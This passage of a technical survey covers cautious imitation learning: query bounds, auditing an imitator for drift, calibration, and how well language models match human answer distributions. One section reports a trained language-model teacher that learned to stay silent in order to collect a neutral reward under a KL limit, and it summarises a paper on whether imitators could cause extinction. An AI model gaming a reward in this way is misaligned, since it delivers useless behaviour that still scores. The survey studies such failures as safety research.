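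Let w be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As with imaginary bets, this holds because the true model's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. The ratio α/w therefore plays the role of δ, so α has to be well below w. If the designer wants to keep one-in-a-million acts rare, α/w has to be very small too, because the imitator has no protection in runs where the true model drops out.

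A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but also makes it ask more often, because it considers less likely models. In the travel agency example, α was 10⁻¹⁴. After 1,000 steps, the plausible models still gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The best-supported model gave it 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11.

### How often it asks, and how unlikely events stay unlikely

The theorem on queries says that, in expectation, the sum of θ³ over all steps, without end, is at most

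s = (|A|/α³)(24/w + 12).

The sum is finite, so the imitator can't keep asking at any fixed rate, but it can still ask infinitely often. For example, if θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and about 20,000 times in the first hundred million. Two of the three factors of θ come from the squared disagreement between plausible models, which has a finite expected total over the steps where the imitator sees the human's choice. The third comes from the probability of seeing that choice, which is θ.

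For ten equally weighted models, two actions and a failure probability of 0.01, w is 0.1, α is 0.001 and s is about 5 × 10¹¹. The theorem limits the expected number of questions in the first t steps to s^(1/3)t^(2/3), which is less than t only after about 500 billion steps. By comparison, a KWIK learner with ten fixed candidates needed at most about 49,000 deferrals at ε = 0.05. In practice, the imitator asks far fewer questions than the bound allows. In the travel agency example, with equal weights on the half-million models, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the imitator asked about 487 times.

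The bound also gets worse quickly as w falls. If the designer keeps α/w fixed, s grows roughly as 1/w⁴, so doubling the number of equally weighted models multiplies s by about 16. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the human at every step for a while and using the resulting weights as the new prior. This helps a lot if a large share of the models disagree with the human early on, but very little if each wrong model differs from the human at only one step and that step is different for each model.

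The theorem on unlikely events concerns whole runs. Let B be an event in the first t steps that has probability p when the human makes every choice. When the imitator acts, the probability that B happens and the true model always stays plausible is at most

t²s / (ln(t²s/(27p)) − 3 ln ln(1 + t^(2/3)s^(1/3)/(3p^(1/3))))³.

This bound goes to zero as p does, but only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³. With the ten models above and t = 100, it falls below 1 only if p is less than about 10^(−74,000). So the theorem proves that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but the bound is useless for events anyone would worry about in practice.

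The weakness comes from events that consist of many steps, because the imitator can make a particular run more likely by a factor of up to 1 + θ at every step. If θ is 0.05 at each of 100 steps, the run can become about 131 times as likely. The limit on questions also holds only on average, so it may not hold for an event made up of the runs in which the imitator asks unusually often. For a single act that is harmful in itself, the much simpler limit of 1 + θ applies.

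The theorem also requires the human and the environment to be "fair", which means that they respond to the same history in the same way whoever chose the earlier actions. A doctor violates this condition if they take more care when the program asks because they know it asks only about difficult patients. Unlike the results for recorded runs, the theorem doesn't require the environment to restart, and the human's choices may depend on the entire history.

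### Using the imitator to restrain another program

Imitation limits what a program can achieve, so designers often let the program pursue a reward while keeping its behavior close to an imitator's. A common method limits the relative entropy D(P‖Q), where P is the program's distribution over runs and Q is the imitator's. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows how this can fail if Q is an ordinary average over models, weighted by plausibility. In an unfamiliar situation, such an average gives some probability to actions the human would never take, because the data can't rule them out.

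Suppose the human never takes a harmful action, but a model with a weight of 0.01 gives it a probability of one half. The average then gives it 0.005. A program that always takes this action has a relative entropy to the average of only ln 200, or about 5.3, which may be within the limit. If Q is instead the minimum over plausible models, it gives the action a probability of zero, and the program's relative entropy to Q is infinite. More generally, as long as the true model is plausible, this Q is never higher than the human's probability, so any program within a given limit of Q is within the same limit of the human.

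The paper's experiment tested for this failure in a language model that played a teacher and earned a reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The teacher's total relative entropy from the original model was limited to 20 per episode. The trained teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Another language model judged the original teacher better in 89% of comparisons. Even with a limit of 10, the trained teacher was often silent. That limit lets the teacher always behave in a way that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the original model. According to the paper, it is implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations contain a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence.

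Limiting total variation distance would be worse, even with a perfect copy of the human. The program could move the permitted amount of probability to whichever action earns the most reward. With a limit of 0.05, 5% of its choices could be an action the human never takes.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) respond to six arguments that a sufficiently advanced program trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including arguments about deception and about a hostile process inside the program. They conclude that advanced imitators probably wouldn't cause extinction. This conclusion is about imitation learning in general and doesn't follow from the theorems about the imitator that asks. Even a perfect imitator might be dangerous if it had powers that no person has ever had, because there are no records of what people would do with them.

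### Computing cost and missing models

Nobody knows how to run this imitator on a general class of models, so *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* gives no experimental results for its remedy. The list may contain every program that computes a policy in linear time, which makes the imitator computable in principle but far too slow. The travel agency example is manageable because the weights of the half-million models split into separate weights for 12 features. The paper suggests that a collection of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but expresses reservations about using one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the important possibilities.

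The guarantees also require the human's true policy to be on the list. Suppose the human takes action a 70% of the time, and the list contains only the two earlier models, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 for a. The human's answers fit the 0.6 model better, and after about 35 of them the 0.9 model's weight falls below 1%. If α is 0.01, the imitator then stops asking and takes action b 40% of the time, although the human takes it only 30% of the time. The minimum keeps the imitator from taking an action more often than the human does only while some plausible model's probability for that action is at or below the human's true rate.

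Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there will always be some mismatch between a person and a computational model of them. They consider it plausible that if the best model on the list rarely causes a bad event, the imitator will rarely cause it either, but they don't prove this. A longer list is more likely to contain a good model, but it lowers each model's weight, so α has to be smaller. The designer can't calculate the right α, because that requires knowing the true model's weight.

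An imitator with a long and varied list of models may also keep asking in unfamiliar situations. If every action gets a probability of zero from at least one plausible model, the minimums are all zero and the imitator can only ask. Asking is safe if a person is available and waiting does no harm, but an imitator driving a car may have to act before the answer arrives.

### Asking for the best action instead

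*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) also studies a learner that asks a person whose answers vary. The learner treats the variation as noise and tries to find the person's most likely answer.

The learner fits a model to the answers so far and works out how far that model could still be from the truth. It also calculates the model's margin, the gap between the probabilities of the most likely answer and the next one. If the possible error is large enough to change which answer is most likely, the learner asks. Unlike Dekel and colleagues' learner, it can handle general classes of models as well as linear rules.

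The learner's regret is the number of extra mistakes it makes compared with someone who knows the true probabilities and always picks the most likely answer. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for any margin ε, the regret and the number of questions are at most of order

εT_ε + R/ε and T_ε + RD/ε².

T_ε is the number of cases in which the true margin is ε or less. R measures how hard it is to fit the class of models, and is of order ln|F| for a finite class F. D, the eluder dimension, is roughly how many inputs can each provide information that the earlier ones did not.

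The learner's aim affects which cases need the most answers from the human. By Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.01, 67 answers are enough to establish which choice is more likely if the rate is 70%, and 6,623 are enough if it is 52%. Estimating the rate to within 0.05 takes 1,060 answers in both cases. Sekhari and colleagues' learner therefore asks far fewer questions where the doctor has a clear preference, but may ask more on near ties. If a near tie means that both options are about equally good, the extra questions are about the cases where the answer matters least.

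For whole runs, they show that a learner with only recordings of a noisy expert may need a number of runs that grows exponentially with run length, much as Sriraman and colleagues later found for slips. Their interactive method avoids this. Its bounds depend on how often the expert's noise-free best policy would reach a situation with a small margin, so near ties that the learner reaches only through its own mistakes don't worsen them. On cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the method matched methods that always ask while asking far less often.

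In their basic algorithm, however, the learner acts before it decides whether to ask, and uses the answer only to improve later choices. A wrong action counts as one more mistake in the regret. An imitator that must not make even one serious mistake has to decide whether to ask, and get any answer, before it acts.

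## Checking that a committed imitator still matches the human

Once a KWIK learner commits in a situation, it stops receiving answers there. If the doctor used to order a blood test for 70% of patients and now orders it for 60%, the imitator keeps ordering at the old rate, and its data don't show the change. The guarantees assume that the doctor's answers are independent draws from a fixed distribution that depends only on the input. To check whether this was ever true and still is, someone has to keep collecting answers from the doctor after the imitator takes over.

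### How each broken assumption shows up

A change in the person is the easiest failure to detect. The doctor may adopt a new guideline or become more cautious after a missed diagnosis, and the frequency of "order" among fresh answers then moves away from the recorded one. A change in the patients can have the same effect. If the doctor bases the decision on pallor, which the record leaves out, the rate also falls when fewer patients are pale, even though the doctor's rule hasn't changed. Relearning the rate then corrects the number of tests but not which patients get them.

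If the doctor remembers and repeats earlier decisions during learning, the learned rate is less accurate than the number of answers suggests. The doctor's answers for new patients will then often disagree with the learned rate from the start, without any trend over time. A more direct check is to show the doctor the same patient's file twice. Two independent answers at a rate of 70% agree 58% of the time. If the doctor's repeated answers agree 90% of the time, about 20 pairs are enough to show that they aren't independent. Agreement that fades over the following weeks suggests memory. If it is still high after months, the doctor is probably relying on something in the file that the imitator can't read.

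A missing input may never affect the doctor's overall rates, so comparing those rates may not reveal it. The auditor also has to note facts outside the record for some of the audited cases and compare the doctor's rates with and without each fact. This finds only facts that somebody thought to write down, whereas the repeated files can reveal that something is missing before anyone knows what it is. Fresh answers can also disagree with the predictions because the true rule is outside the hypothesis class, which is the problem that agnostic KWIK learning addresses.

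Slips don't affect the comparison of rates either, since a doctor who forgets the test for some patients will go on forgetting it. To separate slips from choices, the doctor has to look at the same decisions again. *VariErr NLI* (2024) did this with people who labelled how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the two contradict each other. They explained each label, and in a second round they judged their own explanations. The paper counts a label as an error if the people who chose it reject all their explanations for it. An auditor could likewise show the doctor a sample of patients who didn't get the test and ask whether that was right. If the doctor says 80% of these decisions were mistakes, the intended rate is about 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 94%, and the imitator has been copying the doctor's forgetfulness. The auditor should hide what happened to the patients afterwards, because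 a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look like a slip.

### A schedule of random re-asking

A simple schedule is to hand each case to the doctor with a fixed probability, say 10%, even where the imitator has committed. The selection has to be random, because we can learn little about the other cases from complaints or unusual patients. The doctor should decide without seeing the imitator's choice, and preferably without knowing that the case is part of an audit. The doctor's answer then becomes the action, so the audit adds no error. But with these audits, the number of questions no longer has a fixed limit.

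Suppose the auditor wants to detect a fall in the doctor's rate from 70% to 60%. The auditor collects T fresh answers and raises an alarm if their frequency is too far from 0.7. While the rate is still 70%, the frequency has a standard deviation of √(0.21/T), and an alarm at 1.96 standard deviations goes off by mistake 5% of the time. If the rate is 60%, the standard deviation is √(0.24/T), and 90% of frequencies are below 0.6 plus 1.28 standard deviations. The alarm therefore catches the change at least 90% of the time if

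1.96 √(0.21/T) + 1.28 √(0.24/T) ≤ 0.1,

which gives T = 233. The count rises to about 300 if the 70% is itself an estimate from 1,060 answers. A fall to 65% takes about 910 answers even if the old rate is known exactly, and an audit of this size will almost never catch a one-in-a-million act.

How long the wait is depends on how many cases the doctor re-answers. The last column of the table shows how many more tests the imitator orders in the meantime than the doctor now would:

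| Share of cases re-asked | Cases until 233 fresh answers | Extra tests by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,300 | about 2,300 |
| 5% | 4,660 | about 440 |
| 10% | 2,330 | about 210 |
| 20% | 1,165 | about 90 |

In a situation that comes up 30 times a year, asking the human again in 10% of cases would take 78 years to produce 233 answers. An imitator should probably not commit in situations that are too rare to audit.

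The calculation also assumes that the auditor looks once, at answers that all came after the change. In practice nobody knows when a change will happen, so the auditor wants to check continually. The imaginary gambler who tests claims about a rate can do this if the auditor tops the gambler's money up to one unit whenever it falls below that. The gambler bets that the rate has fallen to 60%, so each "order" multiplies the money by 0.6/0.7 and each "don't order" multiplies it by 0.4/0.3. Without the top-ups, the gambler would slowly lose the money while the doctor stayed at 70%, and would then take a long time to recover after a real change. Statisticians call this method a CUSUM chart. If the alarm goes off at 100 units, standard approximations give a false alarm roughly once in 5,000 fresh answers, and detection about 170 answers after the change on average. A second gambler can watch for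 a rise in the rate.

With 40 situations, the auditor has to divide the 5% false-alarm rate among them. Each situation then needs about 440 fresh answers, or nearly 18,000 in all, compared with 71,920 for learning all the rates. If the doctor has become more reluctant everywhere, a pooled check needs far fewer answers. The auditor subtracts the predicted rate from each answer and averages the differences over all situations, which can reveal a general fall of 10 points with a few hundred answers in total. But if the rate rises in half of the situations and falls equally in the other half, the differences cancel and the auditor misses the change.

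After an alarm in one situation, the designer can switch the imitator back to deferring there, discard the old answers and let it learn the new rate.

### When checking is cheaper than learning

For a yes-or-no choice, checking takes no fewer answers than learning the rate from scratch. Detecting a shift of 0.1 took 233 answers, and learning the rate to within 0.1 takes 185 at δ = 0.05. When there are many possible answers, checking takes far fewer samples than learning. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reviews and extends the known results. Deciding whether a distribution over n answers is equal to a known one or at least ε away takes on the order of √n/ε² samples, while learning it takes on the order of n/ε². For 1,000 possible answers at ε = 0.05, with constants left out, that is about 12,600 samples to check and 400,000 to learn.

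To see where the square root comes from, suppose the auditor has T old answers and T fresh ones. Let Xᵢ and Yᵢ be the number of times answer i occurs in each set. The test adds up

(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − Xᵢ − Yᵢ

over all n answers. (Canonne and colleagues also rescale each term.) If the person hasn't changed, chance alone makes the squared difference about Xᵢ + Yᵢ on average, so the sum is close to zero. Now suppose all n answers were equally likely, and a change of ε in total variation is spread evenly over them. The change raises the sum by about 4ε²T²/n, while chance moves it by about 2.8T/√n. The change therefore stands out once T is some multiple of √n/ε². At that point most of the individual frequencies may still be very inaccurate, but the test needs only their combined effect.

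However, a KWIK imitator only has to be within ε of the person, so with enough data a test for equality will reject an imitator that meets this requirement but isn't an exact match. The auditor would prefer a test that accepts any distance up to ε₁ and raises an alarm from ε₂ upwards. If ε₁ is half of ε₂, this takes on the order of n/(ε₂² log n) samples, only a logarithmic factor fewer than learning. The sum of squares is no longer enough, because very different distances can produce the same sum. If two possible answers are each off by 0.01, the total variation distance is 0.01, but errors with the same sum of squares spread evenly over 1,000 possible answers give a distance of 0.22. Even for a yes-or-no choice, telling a gap of at most 0.05 from one of at least 0.1 takes about 800 samples, compared with 233 without the tolerance.

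The auditor needs far fewer samples if it keeps the person's old answers and compares the fresh ones with them, instead of with the imitator's predictions. If the person hasn't changed, the old and fresh answers come from the same distribution, so the auditor can test for equality. Because both distributions are unknown, the test takes on the order of √n/ε² or n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) samples, whichever is larger. At ε = 0.05, the second expression is larger only with more than 160,000 possible answers. If the imitator's predictions were within 0.05 of the person's distribution when it committed, and that distribution has since moved by less than 0.05, the two are still within 0.1.

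### Why calibration is not enough

Developers often check a predictor's calibration. A predictor is calibrated if the events it gives a 50% chance happen half the time, and similarly for every other probability it predicts. The check needs relatively few answers because it pools cases from many situations, but pooling also makes it much weaker than the KWIK requirement.

Suppose two situations are equally common. The doctor orders the test for 20% of patients in the first and 80% in the second, and the predictor assigns a probability of 50% in both. Out of 1,000 patients, the doctor tests 100 in the first situation and 400 in the second. The total is 500, as predicted, so the predictor is calibrated, but it is off by 0.3 in each situation. An imitator that samples from it tests 250 patients in each, which is 150 too many in the first and 150 too few in the second. A calibration check would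 miss these errors even with more data.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) makes the same point with coins. A calibrated predictor may output 50% because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it can't tell apart two coins with opposite biases. The error in the second case is called grouping loss. For squared error, it is the variance of the true rates among cases that get the same prediction, which is 0.3² = 0.09 for the two situations above. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) points out that if the designer rounds predictions to the likelier choice, grouping loss does the most harm when predictions are close to one half, because the true rates may then fall on either side of it.

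Splitting the cases into finer groups reduces grouping loss, but it leaves fewer answers for estimating each group's frequency. In an example from *Random Forest Calibration* (2025), a decision tree with a single node puts every case in one group and predicts 50% for all of them. Its calibration error is zero, but its grouping loss is 0.15.

An auditor can look for grouping loss by taking cases with the same prediction, splitting them by some feature and comparing the doctor's rates between the groups. A clear difference shows grouping loss, but if there is none, the auditor learns only that this feature doesn't matter. *Beyond calibration* (2022) estimates a lower bound on the loss and warns that sorting predictions into wide bins inflates the estimate. If one bin holds every prediction from 50% to 100%, the true rates in it will vary even for a perfect predictor.

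Pairs of answers can reveal the whole loss. If the doctor's rates are 20% in one situation and 80% in the other, two independent answers from the same situation agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the rate is 50% in both. About 77 pairs are enough to detect the difference at the same error rates as before, and the auditor doesn't have to know what distinguishes the situations. But the answers in a pair must be independent, because a doctor who remembers the first answer will also agree with it more often.

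Kearns and Wu (2017) study how to learn in this case in *Predicting with Distributions*. In their model, a hidden rule assigns each input to one of two types, and each type has its own distribution of answers. They measure the error separately at each input and then average it, because matching the overall mixture isn't enough. To learn the rule, they look for an event that is much more likely under one type than the other and use it as a noisy label for the type. In the doctor's case, "order" is such an event, and guessing the type from a single answer is right 80% of the time. An ordinary classifier can learn the hidden rule from many such guesses. But because the error is an average over inputs, the result may still be badly wrong in a rare situation.

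### How closely language models match people

A language model is an obvious candidate for an imitator because it can assign a probability to any answer. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o almost exactly the doctor's task. They told it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. When asked to describe the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. Over five such tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was at least 0.43 for every prompt that asked for one choice at a time, and 0.03 when the model stated the probabilities. A designer would therefore do better to ask such a model for probabilities and choose with an ordinary random number generator.

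Much of the problem comes from instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows requests. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, calculated the probability that models give to each whole number when asked for a random one. No answers were sampled, so the probabilities contain no sampling error. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model was further from uniform. For one small model choosing between 1 and 30, the distance from uniform rose from 0.135 to 0.966, and the tuned model put nearly all the probability on 17. People aren't uniform either, but their preference is much milder. In pooled studies of 1,770 people who named a number from 0 to 9, 28% chose 7, whereas Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o chose 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 10.

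Jang and colleagues also followed one model through its training. Its average distance from the target distributions was 0.24 before instruction tuning and rose at each of three stages, to 0.44. When they applied only part of the first stage's change to the model's weights, the distance rose less, and when they exaggerated the change, it rose more. This is good evidence that the tuning causes the loss of variety, although the base models missed some of the targets too.

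Survey results are similar. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 opinion questions as 100 different people, each described by age, income and other attributes. The pooled answers were at an average distance of 0.46 from those of real respondents. Chance explains little of this, since 100 draws from the correct distribution over five options would be off by at most 0.1 on average. When the model described the distribution of answers directly, the distance was 0.22. The researchers also repeated some person–question pairs 50 times each, and in 57% of these the model gave the same answer every time. That isn't necessarily an error, since a real person may also hold one firm opinion. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) likewise found that the distribution a model states is closer in shape to human opinion than the one it samples answers from, and that the two can have different most likely answers.

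*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared 45 models with people on 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. Its score is based on the total variation distance between the model's and people's answer distributions, with 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no closer to people than a uniform guess. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, so its distance was still about 59% of the uniform guess's. Ten models scored below zero. Instruction tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, and lowered it where they were most divided. The comparison between base and tuned models is imperfect, because Hu and colleagues read the base models' probabilities directly but asked the tuned models to state theirs.

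Newer models' answers still vary too little. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games and personality surveys, among other tasks. The leading general-purpose models' answers had only 53% to 70% of the standard deviation of human answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked first at predicting individuals but was at the bottom of this range. Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, reached 93% but ranked 18th at predicting individuals. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two other models on varied behavioural data, the models got better at predicting individuals, and their match to human distributions improved far more.

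Models can also come close to human averages while getting the distribution wrong. Moon, Kim and colleagues' *Beyond Averages* (2026) tested models against an unpublished 2010 study of Korean shoppers choosing instant noodles under 12 promotions. The models are unlikely to have seen this study in training. Several predicted well which brand people would choose. For the number of packs, some models came fairly close to the human averages, but even the best was more than twice as far from the human distribution as a baseline that predicted the pooled human answers for every promotion. In another survey experiment, Hoq and Weninger's *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models reproduced the direction of several effects but not consistently their size.

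A model can also rely too heavily on the inputs it has. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested four models on American attitudes and on values in 63 countries. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. No model predicted individuals better than the best simple method based on real people with the same demographics, and larger models didn't solve either problem.

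All these studies report averages over many questions, and none guarantees a match on any particular input. An average distance of 0.22 over 100 questions could mean 0.22 on every question, or a perfect match on 78 and a complete mismatch on the other 22. The KWIK guarantee would require a distance of at most ε on all 100. The studies also mostly compare models with groups of people who each answered once, so the variation they measure is largely disagreement between people, while an imitator of one doctor has to match how that doctor's own choices vary. For a fixed prompt with a short list of possible answers, a designer can calculate the model's answer probabilities almost exactly, as Ansari did, but the doctor still has to supply a few hundred fresh answers in each situation.
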